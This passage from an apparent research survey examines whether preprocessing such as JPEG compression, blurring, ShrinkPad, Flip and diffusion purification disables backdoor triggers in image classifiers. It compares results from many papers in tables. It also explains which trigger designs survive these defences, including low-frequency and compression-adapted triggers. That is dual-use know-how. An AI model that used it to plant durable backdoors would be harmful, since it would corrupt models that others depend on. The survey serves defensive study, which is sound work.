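2. Rewrite each block as a weighted sum of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from uniform grey (the lowest frequency) to something close to a checkerboard (the highest). The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, gives the weights.
3. Divide each weight by a step size and round the result to a whole number.

Software displays the image by multiplying each whole number by its step size and adding the patterns back together. Any weight smaller than half its step was rounded to zero, so its pattern is gone. At quality 50 out of 100, the standard step is 16 for the uniform pattern and 99 for the finest one. Higher quality settings use smaller steps.

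When every pixel in a plain mid-grey block changes by 4 units out of 255, JPEG may preserve or erase the change depending on its pattern. Brightening the whole block gives the uniform pattern a weight of 32, which is exactly two of that pattern's rounding steps, so JPEG preserves it. Alternating between +4 and −4 from pixel to pixel gives the finest pattern a weight of about 26, but this pattern has a much larger step, and 26 is only about a quarter of it. That weight and the smaller weights on the other patterns all round to zero, so the checkerboard disappears.

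In the earlier linear example, q was the fraction of the trigger left after filtering. It is 1 for the first of these two changes and 0 for the second. When q is 0, the trigger has no effect, however far past the decision boundary it had pushed the image. A white patch on a dark background produces weights in the hundreds, so JPEG may blur its edges but keeps most of its brightness.

### The frequency content of triggers

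Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, compared the average DCT spectra of images with and without triggers. In natural photographs, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, so low frequencies dominate, and the strength of a component at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f². Every trigger they examined, including the white BadNets square, a watermark, a faint blended picture and two nearly invisible optimised patterns, added strong high-frequency content.

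The triggers add high frequencies to an image for different reasons. A square has sharp edges, which contain many high frequencies. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels less alike. One of the optimised patterns is itself high-frequency noise. Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on the spectra of artificially altered images, using none of the real triggers, and it detected 98.5% of triggered images on average.

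Removing high frequencies would not necessarily disable all these triggers. A solid 4 by 4 square has roughly 85% of its energy (the sum of its squared pixel changes) in the lower half of the frequency range along both axes. A filter that removes everything else blurs the square but leaves most of it in place.

Zeng and colleagues applied a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies, to random patches and natural pictures before using them as triggers on CIFAR-10. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 75.54%, and clean accuracy was 76.29%, compared with 85.50% for an untampered model. A smooth trigger that they optimised reached an ASR of 97.25% and kept clean accuracy at 84.54%. A backdoor can therefore work without high frequencies, but these results don't show whether a model trained on a sharp trigger still recognises a blurred one.

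### Compressing triggered test images

*Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2022) tested ordinary backdoors by compressing triggered images after training. The networks were a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a VGG-16 on photographs of 100 people from VGGFace. The three triggers were a pattern of Gaussian noise, a logo reading "TEST", and TrojanNN, a pattern computed to activate chosen neurons. The table gives the ASR.

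| Images | Trigger | Uncompressed | JPEG | JPEG2000 | WebP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 100% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 4.0% |
| | Logo | 99.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 86.8% |
| | TrojanNN | 100% | 54.7% | 79.8% | 75.4% |
| VGGFace | Noise | 100% | 11.5% | 14.6% | 12.9% |
| | Logo | 99.8% | 96.1% | 95.3% | 95.1% |
| | TrojanNN | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 96.3% |

After compression, the ASR was below 10% in only three of the 18 results, all for the noise trigger on CIFAR-10, although the abstract gives that figure for common backdoor attacks in general. On faces, the noise trigger's ASR was between 11.5% and 14.6%. TrojanNN's ASR never fell below 54.7% on either dataset, and the logo trigger's never fell below 85%.

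Image size probably explains why TrojanNN did so much better on faces. JPEG always uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, so the same shape varies more slowly within each block when it is drawn larger in a picture 224 pixels wide. A larger picture doesn't help noise that changes from pixel to pixel, because that noise still varies just as quickly within each block.

Xue and colleagues tested the ordinary backdoors at only one setting per format, quality 50 for JPEG and WebP. They varied JPEG quality only for backdoors trained to resist compression. Training on compressed copies of the triggered images raised the attack success rate after compression above 97% in 16 of the 18 combinations, and the other two reached 96.05% and 81.75%.

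*Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) tests the frequency explanation more strictly by comparing two triggers found by the same search procedure. One search could use the whole spectrum and the other only the lowest 18%, roughly. The comparison also includes a BadNets patch and FTrojan, an attack from *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (2021) that strengthens one middle and one high frequency in the colour channels. The table gives the ASR for the paper's CIFAR-10 models when only the test images pass through the filter, with the range of clean accuracy across the four models.

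| Filter | Clean accuracy | BadNets | FTrojan | Whole-spectrum search | Low-frequency search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2–92.9% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 82.7–89.2% | 97.9% | 9.4% | 9.5% | 89.8% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 76.2–79.7% | 92.6% | 8.6% | 8.5% | 75.9% |
| BM3D denoising | 86.0–86.7% | 94.1% | 19.3% | 18.7% | 98.0% |
| Wiener filter, 3 by 3 | 69.1–71.9% | 96.0% | 10.5% | 6.9% | 98.2% |
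| Gaussian blur, 3 by 3 | 66.2–72.2% | 15.1% | 6.5% | 7.8% | 98.5% |

Restricting the search to low frequencies raised the attack success rate under JPEG at quality 50 from 8.5% to 75.9%. Faintness can't explain FTrojan's failure, because the low-frequency trigger was even fainter, with about half the squared pixel change. A weak backdoor can't explain it either, since all four attacks succeeded almost every time without a filter.

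The BadNets patch survived everything except Gaussian blur. It was probably very small, because its reported distortion is about a twentieth that of the white 4 by 4 square in *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain*, or roughly that of a single pixel turned from grey to white. A larger solid patch would keep much more of its brightness under the same blur, so this result is weak evidence about the bigger squares in other experiments.

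Mild compression gave defenders the best tradeoff against FTrojan. JPEG at quality 90 cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 9.4% and lowered the model's clean accuracy only from 92.5% to 89.2%. However, ASR does not measure the share of triggered images that regained their correct label.

### Compressing the training images

*Inevitable Encounters* (Li, Chen and Chen, 2026) studies compression at an earlier stage, before the model is trained. The attacker has to store and distribute the poisoned dataset as compressed files, and the victim trains on the decompressed images. Li, Chen and Chen compressed both clean and poisoned images with a learned codec, a neural network that compresses and decompresses images as JPEG does.

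Besides FTrojan, they tested the warping attack WaNet and BppAttack, which reduces the number of colour levels. The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10.

| Network | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 12.5% | 44.2% | 77.6% |
| Pre-activation ResNet-18 | 11.1% | 16.2% | 51.3% |
| SENet | 11.1% | 16.1% | 28.1% |
| MobileNetV2 | 10.7% | 13.1% | 16.7% |

Ordinary JPEG gave similar results. On ResNet-18, the ASR was 10.8% for FTrojan, 43.9% for BppAttack and 73.3% for WaNet.

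These figures may reflect a failure to plant the backdoor as well as a failure to trigger it. WaNet's results suggest that planting matters a great deal, because its ASR ranged from 16.7% to 77.6% across networks even though the codec removed the same kind of detail for each. A defender who compresses inputs to a finished model can't prevent planting, because the backdoor is already there.

The same caution applies to two clean-label attacks, SAA and Narcissus. On traffic signs, their ASRs after compression were 10.0% and 17.3%, respectively. Li and colleagues describe the triggers in such attacks as tiny, high-frequency adversarial perturbations, so they should be fragile. But they can also be hard to plant. In *Checkerboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) poisoned only 20 CIFAR-10 images, and both attacks had an ASR below 1% even without compression.

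In a separate test that is closer to the claim about preprocessing, Li and colleagues removed the high frequencies from triggered test images, and the ASR of the invisible triggers dropped significantly. This agrees with the FTrojan results above, where the model had also learned the trigger before its inputs were filtered.

Li and colleagues also built a compression-adapted attack, whose ASR with this codec was above 99% on every network and dataset they tested. However, optimising a trigger for one codec does not guarantee that it will work with another. When they optimised the Narcissus trigger with one learned codec in the loop, its ASR rose from 23.5% to 67.5% with that codec but was only 11.1% with a different one.

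### Fine patterns are easy to learn and easy to remove

Attackers have a good reason to use fine detail despite its fragility. Yang and colleagues looked for the faint pattern that stands out most from natural images. If an attacker adds a pattern δ at strength α, and Σ is the covariance matrix describing how natural images vary, their measure of how far the triggered images stand apart is

(α²/2) · δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

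This is large when δ changes an image in a way that natural images rarely vary. Since neighbouring pixels are usually similar, Yang and colleagues approximate the problem as choosing a value gᵢ between −1 and 1 for each pixel so as to maximise, mainly,

Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)²,

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels. The best choice gives every pixel the opposite sign to its neighbours, which makes a checkerboard.

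This trigger reached an ASR of 95.7% on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned images out of 50,000 and changes of at most 10/255 per pixel. A checkerboard with squares two pixels wide reached only 33.9%. The pattern with the highest frequency was thus the easiest to learn, but JPEG stores the highest frequencies least precisely.

Because the checkerboard is regular, we can calculate how much of its contrast remains after smoothing. For example, a 3 by 3 mean filter averages five pixels of one sign with four of the other, which leaves one ninth of the contrast. The table lists the calculated remaining contrast, ignoring image edges, alongside the ASR that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and on 100 classes of ImageNet. All the Gaussian filters are 3 by 3, with width σ.

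| Filter | Contrast left | ASR, CIFAR-10 | ASR, ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | 33% | 96.0% | 80.3% |
| Mean, 3 by 3 | 11% | 65.1% | 50.2% |
| Gaussian, σ = 2 | 8% | 0.9% | 9.7% |
| Mean, 5 by 5 | 4% | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 1% | 0.7% | 12.5% |

The trigger worked well at a third of its original contrast, less well at a ninth, and hardly at all below that. The linear example predicts this kind of threshold. An even more selective filter deleted only the 16 highest of the 1,024 frequencies in each colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. It cut the ASR to 1.2% and left clean accuracy at 94.7%.

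Yang and colleagues probably filtered the training images too, so these results may partly reflect a failure to plant the backdoor during training. Their CIFAR-10 model still classified 93% of clean images correctly after a 3 by 3 blur with σ = 1, whereas the models in the low-frequency comparison classified only 66% to 72% correctly when just the test images were blurred.

Strengthening the trigger helped only when some of it survived the filter. Under JPEG compression at quality 75, the one-pixel checkerboard had an attack success rate of 0.8% on CIFAR-10, and doubling its strength in the test images made no difference. The same change raised the two-pixel checkerboard's rate from 23.9% to 94.6%. The two-pixel version also had five times as many poisoned training images, so spatial frequency may not explain the whole gap between the two patterns.

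### Triggers that behave like adversarial perturbations

Compression disables the noise trigger, FTrojan and probably the one-pixel checkerboard, just as JPEG disables most static iterative adversarial examples. Logos, solid patches and smooth low-frequency patterns survive it. TrojanNN partly survives on small images and survives well on large ones. For WaNet, BppAttack and the clean-label attacks, most of the evidence comes from compressing the training data, so it is less clear how well their triggers would survive compression once a model has learned the backdoor.

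Whether a pattern survives filtering depends on how much of it lies in frequencies that the filter removes. Adversarial attackers, like backdoor attackers, can choose which frequencies to use. Li and colleagues list low-frequency design among the existing ways to make adversarial examples resist compression. A smooth adversarial perturbation may therefore survive JPEG better than a backdoor trigger made of fine noise.

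## Benchmarks that cross many transformations with many backdoor attacks

Whether a trigger survives depends on both the trigger and the transformation, so testing one pair reveals little about other pairs. Two early benchmarks, *DeepSweep* and *TrojanZoo*, cover many pairs. They therefore test the second part of the claim, that preprocessing generally fails against backdoors, better than single experiments do.

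### A search through 71 functions

*DeepSweep* compares 71 image transformations. Of these, 22 move or drop pixels, 16 compress or quantise the image, 27 add noise or change colours, and six are more complex functions that other researchers designed to defend against adversarial examples. The study's researchers wanted a combination that stops eight backdoor attacks. They chose it using three of the attacks and held back the other five to test it.

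One of the three search attacks uses a watermark across PubFig celebrity photographs. The other two use CIFAR-10 triggers made with methods from adversarial attacks. The "L2" trigger is a faint perturbation of limited Euclidean size, while the "L0" trigger changes few pixels and forms a visible pattern in the bottom right corner. Each measurement used 200 images, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The table gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets, for the six best functions that kept clean accuracy above 70% on all three models.

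| Function | CIFAR-10, L2 trigger | CIFAR-10, L0 trigger | Faces, watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.5% (90.0%) | 98.0% (89.5%) | 100% (96.0%) |
| Random shift, rotation and scaling | 64.5% (80.5%) | 25.0% (84.0%) | 87.0% (74.0%) |
| Median filter after brightening | 68.0% (79.0%) | 28.5% (81.5%) | 82.0% (94.0%) |
| Median filter after shrinking | 67.0% (84.5%) | 50.5% (87.0%) | 83.9% (94.5%) |
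| Random shrinking and padding | 65.0% (84.5%) | 62.5% (87.5%) | 94.0% (95.5%) |
| Median filter after darkening | 71.5% (73.5%) | 64.5% (70.5%) | 99.0% (83.5%) |
| Pincushion distortion | 97.0% (71.5%) | 99.0% (89.0%) | 89.0% (95.5%) |

The best function lowered the average ASR from 98.8% to a little under 59%. The 65 functions not in the table, which include JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction, either failed the accuracy requirement or left the average ASR higher than these six did. No single function brought the watermark's ASR below 82%.

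These results support the second part of the claim, at least for single transformations and these three triggers. They don't suggest that defences designed against adversarial examples are especially unsuited to backdoors. Two of the six functions borrowed from those defences are on the list, including the best one, compared with four of the other 65.

### Flip and ShrinkPad on eight triggers

The same benchmark tests the mirroring defence Flip and four-pixel ShrinkPad on all eight attacks. In the "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts each image's predicted class to the next one in the list instead of to a single target class. The table again gives the ASR, with clean accuracy in brackets.

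| Images and trigger | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, square | 100% (95.5%) | 1.5% (91.5%) | 1.5% (94.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, square | 100% (88.0%) | 9.0% (77.5%) | 7.5% (80.0%) |
| Traffic signs, white square | 98.5% (96.0%) | 0.5% (53.5%) | 8.0% (94.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, white square, all-to-all | 67.0% (87.5%) | 2.0% (85.5%) | 13.0% (62.5%) |
| Faces, watermark | 100% (96.0%) | 38.5% (93.0%) | 99.5% (96.0%) |
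| CIFAR-10, watermark | 100% (83.0%) | 88.0% (83.0%) | 100% (72.0%) |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 98.5% (90.0%) | 96.5% (90.0%) | 73.5% (85.5%) |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 99.0% (89.5%) | 97.5% (89.0%) | 98.5% (85.0%) |

ShrinkPad's average ASR is 50.2%, but the four square triggers ended at 13% or below and the other four triggers at 73.5% or above. ShrinkPad reliably stopped the squares and had little effect on the rest, so "generally fails" is a poor description of it.

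The squares failed after small shifts, as they did in Li and colleagues' experiments on the same defences. A watermark covers the whole picture, so most of it still overlaps its old position after a small shift. Mirroring changes a watermark more, which may be why Flip had some effect on the faces.

The L0 trigger is an exception because it survived both defences despite being a local pattern in a corner. The attackers chose as their target the class that an untampered network already assigned to this pattern. The pattern may therefore have pushed the model towards that class wherever it appeared, much as an adversarial patch does. This is conjecture, and it doesn't explain why random shifting, rotation and scaling cut the trigger's ASR to 25%.

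On traffic signs, Flip also reduced clean accuracy to only 53.5%. A mirrored "turn right" sign looks like a "turn left" sign, so the defence removes information needed to tell them apart.

ShrinkPad and Flip did reasonably well compared with other defences in this benchmark. Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, left an average ASR of 54.7%. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger and trains the model to ignore it, left 38.9%. It achieved this only because the researchers supplied the target label when the method couldn't find one.

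### Preprocessing combined with fine-tuning

Since no single function was enough, the researchers combined all six from the first table. They also fine-tuned the backdoored model for five more passes over 10,000 clean images transformed by the six functions. The table below shows the two steps separately, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, L2 trigger | CIFAR-10, L0 trigger | Faces, watermark |
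|---|---|---|---|
| Six functions on the inputs | 42.0% (61.0%) | 13.5% (64.5%) | 36.0% (40.0%) |
| Fine-tuning only | 39.0% (78.5%) | 11.0% (80.0%) | 0.0% (90.0%) |
| Fine-tuning, then six functions | 20.5% (79.0%) | 8.0% (80.5%) | 1.0% (84.0%) |
| Fine-tuning, then three functions | 18.0% (81.0%) | 8.0% (82.5%) | 1.0% (91.0%) |

Without fine-tuning, the six functions together worked much better than any one of them, but clean accuracy fell to between 40.0% and 64.5%. Fine-tuning alone gave a lower ASR for every trigger in the table and preserved far more accuracy.

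The best defence fine-tuned the model with all six functions and then applied three of them to each input: two median filters and one function that randomly shifts, rotates and scales it. Across all eight attacks, the defence reduced the average ASR from 95.4% to 5.3%, and average clean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 83.1%. The researchers used only three of the attacks in their search for a defence. ASR on the other five fell to between 1.5% and 4.5%, so the defence also worked on attacks outside the search.

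This result depended on both fine-tuning and preprocessing, which stopped different triggers. Fine-tuning alone removed the face watermark, while ShrinkPad alone left its ASR at 99.5%. For the square on faces, fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 100%, while ShrinkPad alone cut it to 1.5%, the same as the full defence. Fine-tuning also requires the model's weights and thousands of clean images, which a customer who can only query someone else's model doesn't have.

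*DeepSweep* does not test an attacker who prepares for the defence. It argues that preparing would be difficult because the transformations are random, and suggests switching at random between several combinations of them. This argument is weak because random transformations did not stop adaptive adversarial attacks in 2018, and Li and colleagues' backdoors survived random shrinking and padding after training on randomly transformed images.

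### Three light transformations in TrojanZoo

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *TrojanZoo*, varied the way the attacker builds the backdoor more than the defence. They tested three kinds of preprocessing, all borrowed from research on adversarial examples, against eight attacks:

- Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise to 100 copies of the input and averages the model's predictions.
- Down-upsampling shrinks the image and enlarges it again, which blurs it slightly without moving it.
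- Manifold projection passes the image through an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it so that it resembles ordinary images.

They made ten backdoored models for each attack and tested each on 100 triggered images. Without a defence, every attack had an ASR of at least 93.3%. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Attack | Smoothing | Down-upsampling | Autoencoder |
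|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, a fixed patch | −0.5 | −2.2 | −6.0 |
| TrojanNN, a patch that activates chosen neurons | 0.0 | −0.4 | −37.4 |
| Reflection, a patch that imitates a reflected picture | 0.0 | −5.4 | −78.6 |
| Targeted Backdoor, a patch at a random position | −0.3 | −67.8 | −11.0 |
| Latent Backdoor, built to survive fine-tuning | 0.0 | −4.1 | −42.6 |
| ESB, a separate module that recognises the trigger | −89.1 | −89.9 | −87.8 |
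| ABE, which makes triggered images resemble clean ones inside the network | −0.5 | −0.5 | −4.6 |
| IMC, a trigger and model optimised together | 0.0 | −0.2 | −16.0 |
| Clean accuracy | −0.3 to −0.6 | −4.0 to −4.9 | −10.8 to −11.9 |

Smoothing changed the ASR by 89.1 points for ESB and by half a point or less for the other seven attacks. ESB leaves the original classifier unchanged and attaches a small extra network that overrides the classifier's output when the trigger is present. Pang and colleagues attribute ESB's failure to this hard-coded design, which tolerates almost no change to the trigger pattern. A backdoor built this way can thus be more fragile than most adversarial examples.

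Down-upsampling had a large effect on only one other attack, the patch at a random position. Training with many positions did not protect this trigger from the slight blur. In a separate test, the trigger was also unusually sensitive to fading. Its ASR approached 10%, which is chance level for ten classes, once the patch was at least 80% transparent. Both results are consistent with a trigger that is only slightly stronger than it needs to be to work.

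Pang and colleagues write that defences not aimed at a particular attack face a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. In their later summary, they describe input transformation as "often ineffective against most attacks".

Their settings were very mild, however. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 on what appears to be a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.6 units out of 255. Down-upsampling shrank the image to 95% of its size, or about 30 pixels instead of 32. A defender could have used much stronger settings before losing as much accuracy as with the autoencoder. Stronger noise probably wouldn't have helped, since Li and colleagues' triggers survived noise several times as strong. The results don't show whether shrinking the image further would have helped.

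*DeepSweep* and *TrojanZoo* therefore disagree less than they seem to. *DeepSweep* searched for a defence that works, and its good results depend on fine-tuning. *TrojanZoo* applied three fixed methods at one setting each, mostly to small patches that stay in place, and omitted shifting and mirroring, which work best on such patches.

The autoencoder was the most effective of the three methods in *TrojanZoo*, but an attacker can prepare for it. Pang and colleagues trained their own autoencoder and optimised the IMC trigger on images passed through it. This raised the attack success rate against the defence by 80% for a 6 by 6 patch.

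### The missing adversarial examples

Neither benchmark applies its transformations to adversarial examples, so the results can show which triggers survive which transformations, but not whether adversarial perturbations would survive less often.

Smoothing comes closest to allowing a comparison. The noise in *TrojanZoo* is almost as strong as the noise in Cao and Gong's vote on CIFAR-10, which defeated nearly all static Carlini–Wagner examples. Smoothing only lowered the BadNets ASR from 93.3% to 92.8%. This supports the first part of the claim, although the networks differ and the patch is a much larger change than a minimal perturbation.

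Both benchmarks also leave out how many triggered images got their correct label back.

### Newer attacks

*SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches, and almost none included an attacker who knew about the defence. A selection of defences performed substantially worse when tested on harder datasets and stealthier attacks. Published success rates therefore probably overstate how well defences work, including those that use preprocessing.

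ShrinkPad has worked moderately well against a wider range of triggers. *REFINE* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2025) tested it on CIFAR-10 and 50 ImageNet classes. The table gives the ASR with ShrinkPad. Without it, every ASR was above 93% except that of the label-consistent attack on ImageNet, which was 81.0%.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.4% | 2.7% |
| Blended | 5.9% | 24.5% |
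| WaNet | 34.8% | 40.1% |
| PhysicalBA | 13.7% | 56.7% |
| BATT | 100% | 100% |
| Label-consistent | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 9.3% | 6.4% |

BATT uses image rotation as its trigger, which ShrinkPad does not undo. PhysicalBA, whose attacker trains on transformed images, did better than BadNets on ImageNet but hardly any better on CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues count a defence as a failure if it leaves the ASR above 10% or lowers clean accuracy by more than 10 points. By that standard, ShrinkPad succeeded in six of 14 cases.

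*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a new attack and includes the broadest recent grid of fixed transformations. Its tests are built on BackdoorBench, the platform on which Wu and colleagues ran 11,492 evaluations of 12 attacks and 16 defences. Xu, Yang and colleagues applied five transformations to test images: JPEG compression at quality 75, a 3 by 3 Gaussian blur, a random colour shift, a reduction to 5 bits of colour, and a random affine transformation (a mix of operations such as shifting, scaling and rotation). The table gives the ASR on CIFAR-10.

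| Attack | None | JPEG | Blur | Colour shift | 5-bit colour | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 73.8% | 50.8% | 3.3% | 53.1% | 40.7% | 49.8% |
| Blended | 94.1% | 66.3% | 2.6% | 86.9% | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| BppAttack | 76.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 78.9% | 74.8% | 84.3% |
| Input-aware | 79.6% | 7.2% | 2.6% | 75.1% | 83.8% | 65.9% |
| Low-frequency | 86.1% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 78.2% | 78.2% | 89.5% |
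| SIG | 80.4% | 89.8% | 70.1% | 74.3% | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| SSBA | 99.7% | 1.7% | 18.5% | 94.2% | 94.4% | 87.9% |
| WaNet | 72.0% | 50.6% | 58.7% | 60.0% | 1.2% | 19.8% |
| FLIP (labels only) | 86.3% | 86.9% | 9.3% | 83.8% | 67.3% | 72.1% |
| GCB (labels only) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% |
| *Clean accuracy* | 90.5–93.7% | 60.4–81.7% | 17.9–47.1% | 78.7–86.8% | 41.7–86.2% | 78.8–88.6% |

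FLIP (unrelated to the mirroring defence) and GCB both poison a dataset by changing only its labels. GCB, the paper's own attack, finds a variation that already occurs in the data, such as background colour, and relabels the training images that show it most clearly. At test time, a generator adds the same variation to an image. No transformation brought GCB's ASR below 98.4% on CIFAR-10, but a blur cut it to 67.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

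JPEG compression disabled SSBA, which hides a faint pattern that differs from image to image, but not the smooth low-frequency trigger, which fits the earlier evidence on compression. The blur brought the success rates of five attacks below 10%, but those low rates mean little because clean accuracy also fell below 50%.

Some of the other results are hard to interpret. The affine transformation left BppAttack with an ASR of 84.3% on CIFAR-10 but 0.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the same blur reduced clean accuracy by half a point for the BadNets model and by 46 points for the SIG model. The two models were trained on nearly the same images, so such a large difference casts doubt on some of the individual figures.

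Xu and colleagues also retested the full *DeepSweep* defence with 2,500 clean images instead of 10,000. It still stopped BadNets (1.9%) and also stopped WaNet (4.7%), which was not among the original eight attacks. But it left Blended at 65.5%, the input-aware attack at 75.9% and SSBA at 81.2%. The smaller number of clean images may partly explain these weaker results.

JPEG compression alone did far better on two of these attacks, cutting the input-aware attack to 7.2% and SSBA to 1.7%. *DeepSweep*'s library includes JPEG, but the search did not select it because it was not among the best functions for the three search triggers. So the search found a good defence for the triggers it covered but missed one for triggers made of fine detail. *DeepSweep* warns that its defence may not stop kinds of attack outside its database.

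### The trade-off between attack success and clean accuracy

Chen and colleagues varied the strength of ShrinkPad against BadNets on CIFAR-10. More padding lowered both the attack success rate and clean accuracy. They argue that a defender who doesn't know which features belong to the trigger has to change all of them, including those the model needs to classify clean images.

They support the argument with a theorem. Let F(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives for an image x, and T the transformation. Then

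E‖F(x) − F(T(x))‖ ≤ 2α√K · W₁(μ, μ̃),

where E is the average over images, K is the number of classes and α depends on how the transformed images are distributed. W₁ measures how far the transformation moves the model's internal features: it is the smallest average distance by which one would have to move the original features, μ, to obtain the transformed ones, μ̃. If the features of triggered images barely move, the predictions can't change much, and the trigger survives.

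This explains why a transformation has to disturb the features of triggered images, but it doesn't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. The theorem applies to clean and triggered images separately, so a transformation could move the triggered ones a long way and the clean ones hardly at all. Flip did roughly that to the BadNets square in Li and colleagues' tests. ShrinkPad did the same to the square on faces in *DeepSweep*, but on the CIFAR-10 watermark it lowered accuracy by 11 points and did nothing to stop the attack.

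By Chen and colleagues' standard, the transformation succeeded as a defence in only seven of the 95 combinations of attack and transformation that Xu and colleagues later tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In two of those seven, the ASR was already below 40% without a defence. A defender who picks one fixed transformation without knowing the trigger should therefore expect it to fail.

Much of the accuracy loss occurs because the model was not trained on transformed images. With GCB on CIFAR-10, applying JPEG only to test images lowered clean accuracy from 92.6% to 77.6%. When Xu and colleagues applied it during training instead, clean accuracy was 93.0%. The ASR was 100% in both cases. Training on transformed images can therefore allow a stronger transformation with less loss of accuracy, as fine-tuning did in *DeepSweep*, but the trigger may still survive it.

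In some systems, strong preprocessing barely reduces normal performance but gives almost no protection against a backdoor. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) plants a backdoor in a model that controls a robot, with an object in the scene as the trigger. The defences were JPEG at quality 20 and strong Gaussian noise. The robot still completed about 91–95% of its tasks when the trigger was absent, but the ASR was at least 87%. The paper attributes the high ASR to the fact that the trigger depends on what the object means, not on fine image detail.

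## Preprocessing that rebuilds the image with a learned model

A fixed filter strong enough to disable most triggers also removes detail that the classifier needs. A generative model trained on ordinary pictures might restore that detail without restoring the trigger, since its training data includes many cats and cars but probably not the attacker's pattern. If this works, preprocessing could succeed against backdoors much more often than it does with fixed filters.

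### Autoencoders and masked images

Chen and colleagues trace the use of preprocessing against backdoors to *Neural Trojans* (2017), in which Yuntao Liu, Yang Xie and Ankur Srivastava placed a pre-trained autoencoder in front of the suspect model. An autoencoder trained on clean images should reproduce common shapes well and unfamiliar patterns badly. The autoencoder tested in *TrojanZoo* weakened several triggers but had little effect on a BadNets patch.

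Sun, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Mask and Restore*, rebuild only the suspicious parts of the image. Their defence, BDMAE, uses a masked autoencoder, which fills in missing parts of a picture. It divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid and works in four steps:

1. Hide a random 75% of the squares and let the network fill them in. Repeat this with 25 different masks.
2. Give each square a suspicion score. The score is high if the filled-in version looks different from the original, or if hiding the square tends to change the classifier's label.
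3. Refine the scores over ten rounds by hiding connected groups of high-scoring squares, because most triggers are in one piece. If the label changes, raise the scores of the hidden squares.
4. Replace the most suspicious squares with the network's version and classify the result.

BDMAE needs only the classifier's predicted labels, so a customer of an online service can use it. The larger of its two versions cut the ASR from 99.0% to 0.7% on 500 CIFAR-10 images, with patches one to three pixels wide as triggers. It was less suited to detailed photographs, lowering clean accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes from 82.3% to 69.5%.

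BDMAE depends on finding the trigger in one part of the image, and Sun and colleagues list triggers that cover the whole image as a limitation. When other researchers tested BDMAE on the Blended attack, which uses such a trigger, the attack success rate stayed at 99.88%.

### Adding noise and removing it

Diffusion purification treats the whole image. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into pictures by removing a little noise at a time. To purify an image x₀, the defender first adds noise,

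xₜ = √ā · x₀ + √(1 − ā) · ε,

where ε is random Gaussian noise and ā falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise grows. The defender then runs the diffusion model from xₜ back to a noise-free picture. *DataElixir* (2023) repeats the whole cycle several times to remove more of the trigger.

If pixel values run from −1 (black) to 1 (white) and ā is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. An adversarial perturbation of 8/255 of the range shrinks to 0.06 per pixel, about a fifth of the noise, so the model is unlikely to preserve it. Turning a black pixel white is a change of 2, which shrinks only to 1.9, six times the noise. For the noise to hide the white pixel as well as it hides the perturbation, ā would have to fall below 0.01, and the noise would then hide the photograph too.

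Adversarial purification involves a milder form of this trade-off. *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics* (2023) notes that long noising is guaranteed to remove the perturbation, while short noising keeps the result similar to the input. One remedy is to guide the denoising with the attacked image, but this may also help restore a trigger.

In 2022, Weili Nie and colleagues introduced DiffPure, which uses a diffusion model to purify adversarial examples. Sun and colleagues tested it on backdoors, making it one of the few methods with results on both attacks. On their 500 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure cut the ASR from 99.0% to about 16%, but BDMAE did much better. The trigger was still visible in some purified images, and DiffPure also changed facial features and sometimes failed to recover the digits on traffic signs. The diffusion model worked at 256 by 256 pixels, so the researchers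 had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 images first, which may have made the results worse.

### Adaptive attacks on diffusion purification

DiffPure's result on triggers is for a static attack. Static adversarial examples are easier for it because the perturbation is usually small compared with the noise it adds. Its reputation for robustness is not based only on static tests. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes diffusion purification as the state of the art among purification defences and notes that general frameworks for breaking defences had failed against it.

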